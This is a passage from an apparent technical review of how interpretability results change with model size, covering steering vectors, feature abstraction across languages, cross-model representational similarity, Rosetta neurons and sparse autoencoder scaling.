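Their evidence on damage is mixed. As steering strength increased, the larger model's text lost coherence more slowly, and they conclude that larger models resist damage better. But the larger, 70-billion-parameter model rated the coherence, and it may favor text like its own. The pattern reversed on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. With vectors built from 89 examples and a strength of 2, the larger model's score fell by 8.4 percent, while the smaller model's rose by 3.7 percent. Neither model responded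 clearly to steering on realistic questions that differed from the examples used to build the vectors.

Billa measured both readability and steering in five sizes of Pythia, using 23 pairs of concepts such as Europe and Asia. Readability here is the share of prompts for which the model's output matrix, applied at the best layer, ranks the right word first. The steering effect is the increase in the target word's probability.

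| Pythia size | Mean readability | Mean steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 0.037 |

Readability increases with each increase in model size. Billa also describes a 3.4-fold increase in the steering effect, but this depends entirely on the smallest model. The 410-million-parameter model responds to steering as much as one 17 times its size. Billa's count of "steerable" concepts grows from 5 to 9, but he defines a concept as steerable if its readability exceeds 0.1, so the count doesn't measure steering.

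Within a single model, more readable concepts tend to respond better to steering. In the largest Pythia model, the rank correlation between readability and steering effect is 0.86. Such high correlations are partly due to concepts with almost no readability and almost no steering effect. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the correlation is also 0.86 over all concepts, but only 0.50 over the nine with readability above 0.1.

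Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that well-separated activations predict successful steering, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* concludes that measures of separation are poor predictors.

A much broader comparison shows no simple trend with size either. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their methods extract a vector from worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and insert it to make the model do the task without examples. Success varied widely across model families and sizes, and many models showed no improvement. With that much variation, comparing only two or three models can easily suggest a trend in either direction.

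### Why steering may not follow reading

These results show that probes can become more accurate as models grow while the effect of steering stays flat or weakens. One reason is that probe error depends on how far a concept's signal stands out from the noise, while steering depends on how strongly later layers respond to a change in the activations. A wider residual stream could reduce the noise without changing that response.

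Less interference might instead reduce steering's side effects. Hao and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3, with widths of 4,096 and 8,192. Doubling the width would reduce the typical overlap between random directions by a factor of 1.4. That could explain some of the larger model's tolerance for high steering strengths, but not the threefold stretch or the greater loss on MMLU.

Redundancy may also explain why steering is weaker in large models. If several directions control refusal in a large model, the others may maintain the original behavior when researchers push along only one. Wollschläger and colleagues reported results that make this plausible, but they didn't test whether redundancy weakens steering. Researchers could test this by pushing along several directions at once, keeping the total size of the push fixed, and checking whether the gap between small and large models closes.

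Ali and colleagues propose that steering weakens in larger models because the additional later layers "drown out" the added vector, but their own results don't fit this well. Steering worked best about 40 percent of the way through the three Llama-2 models, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so roughly 19, 24 and 48 layers follow the added vector. If those layers were drowning it out, steering should weaken most between the two larger models, but almost all of the decline comes between the two smaller ones. Later layers may still compensate in other ways, as they sometimes do when researchers remove a component.

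Larger models may also detect errors in their own text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward subjects unrelated to the question. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered toward body positions. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability while the steering was still active.

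To make the comparison fair, McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength so that first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100. The 70-billion-parameter model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of trials, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. The researchers can't tell whether size, architecture or training caused the difference. They counted only explicit restarts, so they may have missed recoveries without one.

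Much of this recovery seems to be a response to the off-topic text rather than to the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered 70-billion-parameter model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases. Scoring only the finished answer would therefore make steering look weaker when a model recovers, even if the added direction affected its first sentences just as strongly.

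## Whether features become more abstract as models grow

A feature is more abstract when it responds to the same idea across more wordings, languages, images and examples. Researchers test this by changing an input's form but not its meaning and checking whether the same feature is still active. A direction for truth or refusal is most useful if it works in any language and any wording. If a model represented refusal separately in English and Chinese, a researcher who had found the English direction would still have to find the Chinese one.

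Abstraction is different from specialization, meaning how narrow a feature's topic is. A feature for lithium is narrow, but it is also abstract if it responds to the metal's name in any language and to a photograph of it. A feature for words ending in "-ing" applies to far more text but only tracks spelling. Abstraction is also different from familiarity, meaning whether people already have a word for the concept. A feature can respond to one idea in many forms even if nobody has named that idea.

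Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond both to images of a thing and to its name in many languages, while the features in an earlier toy model were "rather superficial". But the two models differ in many ways besides size, so size may not explain why Sonnet's features are more abstract.

### One text in three languages

Translations allow a closer comparison. Anthropic's researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. At each layer, they listed every feature that was active anywhere in each version, then computed

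overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If a paragraph activates 100 features in English and 100 in Chinese, with 40 in common, the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only the overlap above that baseline suggests that the model represents the shared meaning.

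Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The overlap was low in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words, and higher in the middle. The difference between the models was especially clear when one of the two languages compared was Chinese. English and French share an alphabet and many spellings, so some of their overlap could come from similar-looking words, but that can't explain an overlap with Chinese.

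Haiku's later layers also use the shared features. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in all three languages and found 27 features that seemed to be multilingual, 20 of which were active on all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. The swap required about four to six times the features' natural strength. The sharing was incomplete, because only 10 of the 27 features substantially influenced the answer in every language, and the features for "large" tended to promote English words more strongly than others.

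The researchers ran these replacements only on Haiku, so the evidence about size comes from comparing the overlap in two models. The smaller model may have less overlap only because it learned less Chinese. The result also depends on the learned dictionaries that define the features. If a dictionary has separate entries for "large" in English and Chinese, the measured overlap falls even though the model hasn't changed.

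Training data could matter too. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on different mixtures of languages but did not vary model size. They also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers. Training models of several sizes on one mixture, and building equally good dictionaries for each, would give a much better estimate of the effect of size.

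### Which training texts affect an answer

An older line of evidence looks at training data instead of features. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a particular text were added to its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In its standard form, the influence of a text z on an output f is

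influence ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and L(z, θ) is its loss on the text z. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction of parameter change that increases that loss fastest. H describes how the overall training loss curves around the current parameters, and its inverse converts the gradient for one extra text into a shift in θ. Multiplying that shift by ∇f(θ) gives the resulting change in the output. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, or nearly 3 × 10²¹ entries at 52 billion parameters, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it.

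Grosse and colleagues describe "increasing abstraction with scale", meaning that as models grow, the training texts that most influence an output are related to it more by their ideas and less by their words. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". If the most influential texts all repeat that phrase, the answer depends heavily on memorized wording. If they include a report on the Australian parliament that never uses the phrase, the model has learned something less tied to wording.

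They also found that influence fell to nearly zero when the key phrases in a training text came in the opposite order. A text stating that Canberra is the capital of Australia would therefore do almost nothing to help a model complete "The capital of Australia is", although a person would call this the same fact. This is a failure of abstraction by the definition used here.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior. Another is the error in approximating the inverse Hessian (H⁻¹), which they attribute to the size of the models. If that error varies with size, some of the apparent change in influential texts could come from the method rather than the models.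 The trend Grosse and colleagues reported agrees with the translation result, but it is weak evidence on its own.

### Whether models come to resemble each other

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even when the models learn from different data or from images instead of text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. It is relevant to abstraction because a photograph of a lighthouse and the caption "a lighthouse at dusk" are very different inputs. If an image model and a language model organize many such pairs in the same way, both are probably representing what the pairs depict.

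One way to measure this is to compare nearest neighbors. For each image in a collection, a researcher finds the ten other images whose representations in an image model are closest to that image's. She then finds the ten other captions whose representations in a language model are closest to that of the image's caption. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two lists have in common. This measure is local because it ignores everything outside the two lists. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items at once.

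Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. The chance score for CKA rises with the ratio of model width to number of items. At 1,024 items, that ratio is 0.75 for a width of 768 and 8 for a width of 8,192. The expected neighbor overlap between two unrelated models doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbors and n items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbors and 1,024 items.

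Depth adds another bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer image model and a 12-layer language model have 144 pairs of layers, while the same image model and an 80-layer language model have 960. The highest of 960 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times. They took the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded, τ, as the new zero:

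calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

Here s is the original score, and 1 is the highest possible score. When τ is 0.35, an original score of 0.40 becomes 0.08.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. So better language models match image models more closely on which items are near each other, but there is little evidence that they match more closely on the overall arrangement. They also don't match on how far apart the neighbors are. A comparison with video models gave a similar result, except that agreement stayed limited when the video model was small, no matter how large the language model was.

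This is the best evidence here that representations depend less on surface form as models improve, though it ranks models by performance rather than by size. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, but that image and language models still agree far less with each other than models of the same kind do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend when they measured similarity with CKA, and that researchers still disagree about what the models are converging on.

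Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, studied only language models and measured how well 16 of them agreed on which sentences are similar. On ordinary web text, the correlation between two models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbors. This is compatible with the neighbor result from Gröger and colleagues, which concerns how agreement changes as models improve rather than how strong it is in a fixed set of models. Local agreement can be the only kind that grows even if it is weaker than overall agreement at every size.

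Wu and Khosla's results also show that models can have similar representations without those representations being abstract. Within groups of 50 sentences that had the same meaning but different wording, the correlation between models was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 for sentences with different meanings. Since the meaning was fixed, the correlation within these groups must have come largely from differences in wording. If both models had represented only the meaning, each would have represented the 50 sentences almost identically, leaving almost no differences to correlate.

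Meaning also contributes to the agreement between models. In another test, one model received the original sentences while the other received versions with many of the same words but a different meaning. Agreement fell most when the change affected logical scope, as in the difference between "not all the students passed" and "all the students did not pass". Language models therefore represent both wording and meaning in similar ways, and researchers can't tell from a single similarity score which of these similarities grows with model size.

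### Concepts a model can put into words

A paper that Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tests abstraction in another way, by checking whether one representation of a concept works in many different tasks. The researchers look for representations that a model is ready to express in words, even if it doesn't go on to say them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix J_ℓ, and converts the result into scores for words:

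lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average shows what an activation tends to make the model output in general, rather than in one particular text.

The lens gives each word a direction at each layer, so the researchers can swap one concept for another. When they replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model gave the answers for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. At least some concepts therefore have a representation that many later computations can use. This is stronger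 evidence of abstraction than a feature being active in many texts.

The paper is mostly about one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it compares model sizes in two places. In the first, models had to infer an unstated concept before answering, such as working out that the animal that spins webs is a spider before giving its number of legs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps succeeded 54 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and 70 percent of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. In the second, the researchers told models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models.

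Neither result shows much about size. The gap between 54 and 70 percent is eight prompts out of 50, which could be chance, and there is no further gain from Sonnet to Opus. A swap can also fail because the model's representation doesn't match any single word, even if it is just as abstract. The lens's directions also account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations, and the features outside it are mostly about grammar and other low-level details. The part of a model that the lens covers could therefore become more abstract with size while the rest changes little or gains more low-level features.

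### Whether abstract features are easier to interpret

Abstract features help researchers who look for named concepts. If one direction represents a concept in every language, a probe trained on English labels has a good chance of working in Chinese. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction in their largest model that worked for opposite kinds of comparison. Abstraction can also leave fewer features to describe, because one feature for "large" can replace three language-specific ones.

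However, each feature may become harder to describe. A concrete feature is easy to recognize because the same word appears in the passages that activate it most. A more abstract feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is active on simple sums, but also in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. It is even active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, which don't look like addition. Volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began.

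Somebody who saw only the citations might reasonably call this a feature for academic references. The researchers identified it by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting when the feature was active. When they replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature is easy to understand with the right test, but somebody reading only the passages might not think of that test.

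Abstraction also removes context that a researcher may need. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, earlier work found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the AI assistant. A direction for deception that worked this way would be active both when a model summarized a novel about a con man and when it lied to its user, so it would be useful for finding the topic of deception but poor for catching lies. The lens has a similar limitation, because it can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present but not how the model relates them.

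### Concepts without names

A model that surpasses people at some task may use concepts that nobody has named. Olah worried about this at the far end of his curve, where concepts are crisp but alien. A researcher can't train a probe for a concept she has never thought of, because she can't label the examples.

Methods that describe activations in words have trouble with such concepts too. The Jacobian lens can name a concept only if the model's vocabulary has a single token for it. For example, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, which the reader has to put together. In some places, the top words made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these readings are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something meaningful they failed to recognize. If unnamed concepts become more common as models grow, the lens might miss them even as its readings of familiar concepts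 improve.

Research on chess has tested whether people can learn such concepts. In 2023, Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They looked for directions in its activations linked to its choice of moves, and kept those that human games didn't already reflect and that another network could learn from examples. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on further positions afterward.

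The grandmasters learned from concepts that had no names, so an unnamed concept isn't necessarily beyond human understanding. But the study involved only four people, all among the best chess players in the world, and the researchers could check the players' answers against AlphaZero's moves. It may be much harder to find suitable examples of a concept that a language model uses across many subjects, or to check whether a person has understood it.

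## What happens to single neurons as models grow

A feature can become more abstract without any single neuron becoming easier to interpret, because the feature's direction may be spread over thousands of neurons. Bottom-up researchers would still like features to correspond to single neurons, since neurons are already separate parts of the network and can be found without training a sparse autoencoder. Larger models have more neurons, so in principle more features could each have their own neuron. This seems to happen for some features, but most of the added neurons remain hard to interpret.

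### Probes limited to a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for individual neurons that encode specific features. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 detects French text about as well as one with k = 256, a single neuron carries most of the information. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

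On average, the larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the effect of size varied a lot between features. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and the smallest models used the fewest neurons for some very simple properties of the text.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two processes have opposite effects on how many neurons a probe needs to detect a feature. A larger model can give rarer features their own neurons, but it may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and online comments capitalized for emphasis. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the large model, even though each neuron is more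 specific.

A neuron that is easy to label may matter less in a larger model. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest, which has about 524,000.

Labels based on a neuron's strongest responses can also mislead. Over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of one neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", but the neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". A researcher who read only the top 20 passages would think the neuron was monosemantic.

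### Neurons that recur in other models

Sparse probing requires a list of concepts. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, instead looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which behave alike in separately trained models. A neuron that responds to one common feature of text probably has a counterpart in another model, but one that mixes several features probably doesn't, because another model is likely to mix them differently.

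To find these neurons, the researchers run two models of similar size on the same 10 million tokens or so. The models may split words differently, so activations are averaged over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. The researchers then compare every neuron u in one model with every neuron v in the other, whatever layers they are in:

sim(u, v) = (1/T) × Σ [(u_t − μ_u)/σ_u] × [(v_t − μ_v)/σ_v]

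Here u_t and v_t are the two activations at position t, T is the number of positions, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which equals 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion. Two neurons count as a pair only if each is the other's best match. If u's best match in the second model is v, with a correlation of 0.6, but v has a correlation of 0.8 with another neuron in the first model, then u and v aren't a pair.

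Dravid and colleagues did this for models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of Rosetta Neurons, R, followed a power law in the number of neurons, N:

R = c × N^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the families compared. The models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. If α is 0.6, the number of shared neurons grows about tenfold (50^0.6) over that range, while their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of its initial value (50^(−0.4)). The number would grow about sevenfold if α were 0.5 and fifteenfold if it were 0.7, so the share falls for every α between 0.5 and 0.7.

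Having more neurons to compare doesn't seem to explain the additional matches. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number didn't rise steadily with size. When the researchers shuffled one trained model's text positions, so that they were comparing activations from different parts of the text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The trend was similar when a neuron had to recur in three families instead of two, and when the researchers compared image generators with image recognition models, which had up to about 5 billion parameters.

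The falling share could still be partly due to the matching rule, because a larger model has more neurons that could displace any given one as the best match. Dravid and colleagues tested this on Pythia and OPT by also accepting pairs in which each neuron was among the other's closest few matches. They found more pairs, but the exponent stayed well below 1.

### Unused neurons

Some neurons outside the shared group appear to be unused, rather than responding to a mix of features. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons output exactly zero when they are inactive, which makes unused ones easy to count. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network,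 and larger models had more of them. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in that text.

A neuron whose output never changes can't correlate with anything, so it can't be a Rosetta Neuron. Every comparison of language models that Dravid and colleagues made above about 1.5 billion parameters includes an OPT model, so unused neurons may explain some of the fall in the share of Rosetta Neurons at those sizes. They probably don't explain most of it, because the share fell fivefold, and even if 70 percent of the neurons in the first half of a model were unused, excluding them would raise the share by only about half. The comparison of Pythia with GPT-2, which includes no OPT model, also had an exponent below 1, though it covers only the smaller sizes.

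Voita and colleagues also counted neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if it activated at least 95 percent of the time on each of up to five tokens, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activity. One neuron responds to "weather" with or without a capital letter. Larger models had more of these detectors. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351, about 0.2 percent of its roughly 2.4 million neurons.

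### A limited budget for clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for both the growing number and the shrinking share. They assume that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so most features can't have a dedicated neuron. They rank features by how much each helps the model's predictions, with rank r = 1 the most helpful, and assume that this importance falls as r^(−β), with β > 1.

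Each feature has an isolation score, s_r. It is measured in the neuron that carries the feature most cleanly, and it divides the variation due to that feature by the variation due to everything else. A score of 3 means that three quarters of the neuron's variation comes from the feature. Training is then treated as if it chose the scores to

maximize Σ r^(−β) × log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

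The budget, κN, is proportional to the number of neurons because N neurons have a limited total activity to divide among the features. The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Raising a feature's score from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 times its importance, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01 times its importance. It is therefore better to make an important feature fairly clean and then use some of the budget for the next one.

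In the best allocation, another unit of budget would bring the same gain for every feature that receives any. Setting those gains equal gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The scores add up to roughly r₀^β/(β − 1) when r₀ is large. Since this total has to equal the budget, the cutoff grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than the number of neurons.

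With β = 2 and κ = 1, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the cutoff is rank 101 for a model with 10,000 neurons and rank 1,001 for one with a million. The isolation scores for three features would be:

| Feature's rank | Score with 10,000 neurons | Score with 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
| 200 | 0 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the number of neurons a hundredfold multiplies the cutoff rank by ten. The feature at rank 10, which was already clean, becomes much cleaner. The feature at rank 200 gets a fairly clean neuron for the first time, and the one at rank 2,000 stays mixed with others. If a feature must be above some fixed score to be clean enough to match across models, the number of matchable features also grows tenfold.

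This account would explain the observed pattern, but the power law isn't strong evidence for it. Nobody measured β in these models, and any exponent α below 1 fits if β is set to 1/α. Dravid and colleagues also ran simulations that reproduced the predicted trends, but they had built the predicted scores into the artificial activations. The simulations therefore test whether the matching procedure would detect such a pattern, not whether real training produces it. The account also predicts that shared neurons become more selective as models grow while the others don't, and this prediction is a better test.

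### Selectivity and specialization

For language models, the researchers tested this prediction by comparing each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. They computed the excess kurtosis of the results, which is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. In Pythia, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons, while for other neurons it declined and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 gave similar results. This measure captures only a neuron's effect on the output, so a neuron could score high and still respond to unrelated kinds of text.

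For image models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. As models grew, GPT-5.4 judged more of the Rosetta Neurons monosemantic and fewer of the others. Twenty images can miss much of what a neuron responds to, as the "Schönhe" neuron shows. When the researchers varied the number of images from 2 to 50, GPT-5.4 judged fewer neurons monosemantic as it saw more images, but the gap between the two groups persisted. In a separate check, it predicted with 79 percent accuracy which of ten new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

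We should expect some gap at any model size, because matching favors neurons dominated by one feature. The informative result is that the gap widens as models grow.

The subjects that activate the shared neurons also change as models grow. For each Rosetta Neuron in Pythia, the researchers collected the 20 passages that activated it most and compared their subjects with those of the whole text collection, which was 12 percent code and 3 percent mathematics. In larger models, code and mathematics were increasingly overrepresented among these passages, while general prose and conversation declined. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of text, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code. Randomly chosen neurons outside the shared group showed no such shift. This fits the idea that larger models give neurons to features further down the ranking, but it doesn't show that a concept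 such as deception would get a neuron.

Dravid and colleagues used the average activation of one of these neurons, which responded to JavaScript in Pythia-6.9B, to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. They had chosen the neuron beforehand, using different text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98. A neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript, but had no counterpart in the other model, scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. Selecting with this second neuron often returned code in other web languages, such as PHP.

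The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, where lower means better prediction. Perplexity was 3.02 with the Rosetta Neuron's selection, 3.01 with the true JavaScript functions, 3.23 with the other neuron's selection and 3.59 with a random one. The experiment covered only one neuron of each kind at one model size, so it doesn't establish how many Rosetta Neurons are this selective or whether the number changes with scale.

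Dravid and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Neurons that match across models are only part of what models share, since attention heads, circuits and directions spread over many neurons may recur too. Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on how finely people divide concepts. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" is the concept, but two if each species is a separate concept. The DINOv3 family of image models didn't follow the power law. Its training adds constraints on the intermediate activations, so the trend seems to depend on how a model is trained as well as its size. The study tested only base language models, so the effect of later chat training is unknown.

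### The average neuron

An earlier study of image models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), found that scale did not make units easier to interpret. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images.

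With real photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy did not improve with larger models or larger training sets, and two of the newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet, a model almost a decade old. Accuracy dropped sharply for every model when the two new images were harder to tell apart.

Zimmermann and colleagues picked about 84 units at random from each model, which could explain why their conclusion differs from that of Dravid and colleagues. Suppose a small model has 40,000 neurons, of which 4,000 are shared with other models. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 2 million neurons would have about 42,000 shared ones, so their proportion would fall from 10 percent to 2 percent. A random sample of 84 would then include about eight shared neurons from the small model and two from the large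 one. Even if those two were much cleaner, they would hardly affect the average. The studies also differ in other ways, since the nine models vary in design and the largest has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Optimists and pessimists can both cite these invented numbers. An optimist can point out that the larger model has 38,000 more shared neurons and that they are more selective on average. A pessimist can reply that the number of other neurons has grown from 36,000 to nearly 2 million, and that a neuron picked at random is less likely to have a clear meaning.

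Even the mixed neurons can be informative in combination. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. The unrelated phrases are mostly different for each neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested. None of the three neurons is enough on its own, so researchers have to look for combinations of neurons to find such features.

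## How many features a larger model holds

A sparse autoencoder learns a whole dictionary of directions at once, so researchers don't have to look for useful combinations of neurons one concept at a time. Most of these directions have no close match among the neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82 percent of the directions they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the direction's activation. Researchers use the size of the dictionary a model needs as a rough count of its features.

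### From an activation to a few latents

In a small example, the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the encoder and decoder share these directions and the offset is zero. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction and adds the products, which gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps the 5 and sets the other scores to zero. The decoder multiplies 5 by (0.6, 0.8) and gets (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction.

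Without the third latent, the autoencoder would keep the 4 and rebuild (0, 4), a squared error of 9 compared with the activation's squared length of 25. So a larger dictionary can lower the error when k is fixed. But the third latent doesn't have to match a feature, because the model may have only two features, such as "Australian" and "city", that are both active here. With k = 2, the first two latents would rebuild the activation perfectly without the third. The number of latents needed for a given error therefore depends on both how many features the model has and how many latents can be active at once.

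### More latents for the same error

Gao and colleagues compared models that share GPT-4's design by reading the residual stream five sixths of the way through each model, on passages of 64 tokens. They divided each error by the error from always guessing the average activation. Larger models needed more latents at k = 32 to reach the same error. They also had a worse exponent, meaning that the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, so the gap in latents needed widens as the target error gets lower. For example, if the error fell as n^(−0.20) in a small model and n^(−0.15) in a large one, where n is the number of latents, halving it would take 32 times as many latents in the small model and about 100 times as many in the large one.

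For GPT-4 itself, they fitted a formula in both n and k. At k = 32 it becomes

error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199

With 16 million latents, this gives an error of about 0.30. Two thirds of that is the constant, which extra latents don't reduce. Halving the remaining third would take about 70 times as many latents.

The obvious explanation for the trend across sizes is that larger models have more features, but they may also have more features active at once. If a small model has 30 features active on a typical token and a large one has 60, then 32 active latents can represent each of the small model's features separately, but not each of the large model's. The large model's dictionary would need latents for common combinations of features, and a thousand features can form 499,500 pairs. It could therefore need to be larger even if both models had the same features. Repeating the comparison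 at several values of k would help separate the two explanations.

Reconstruction error also doesn't show how much of a model's ability a dictionary preserves. To measure that, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent dictionary. Its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary looks much better on an older measure, scoring 98.2 percent on a scale where the original model scores 100 percent and replacing the activations with zeros scores 0. But zeroing them harms prediction so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference.

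### What a larger dictionary costs

A larger dictionary needs more training text as well as more latents. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before the error stopped improving grew as about n^0.65. If compute is proportional to latents times tokens, then

compute ∝ n × n^0.65 = n^1.65

Ten times as many latents therefore take about 45 times (10^1.65) as much compute, and a hundred times as many take about 2,000 times as much. Larger subject models usually need still more compute because their activation vectors are longer.

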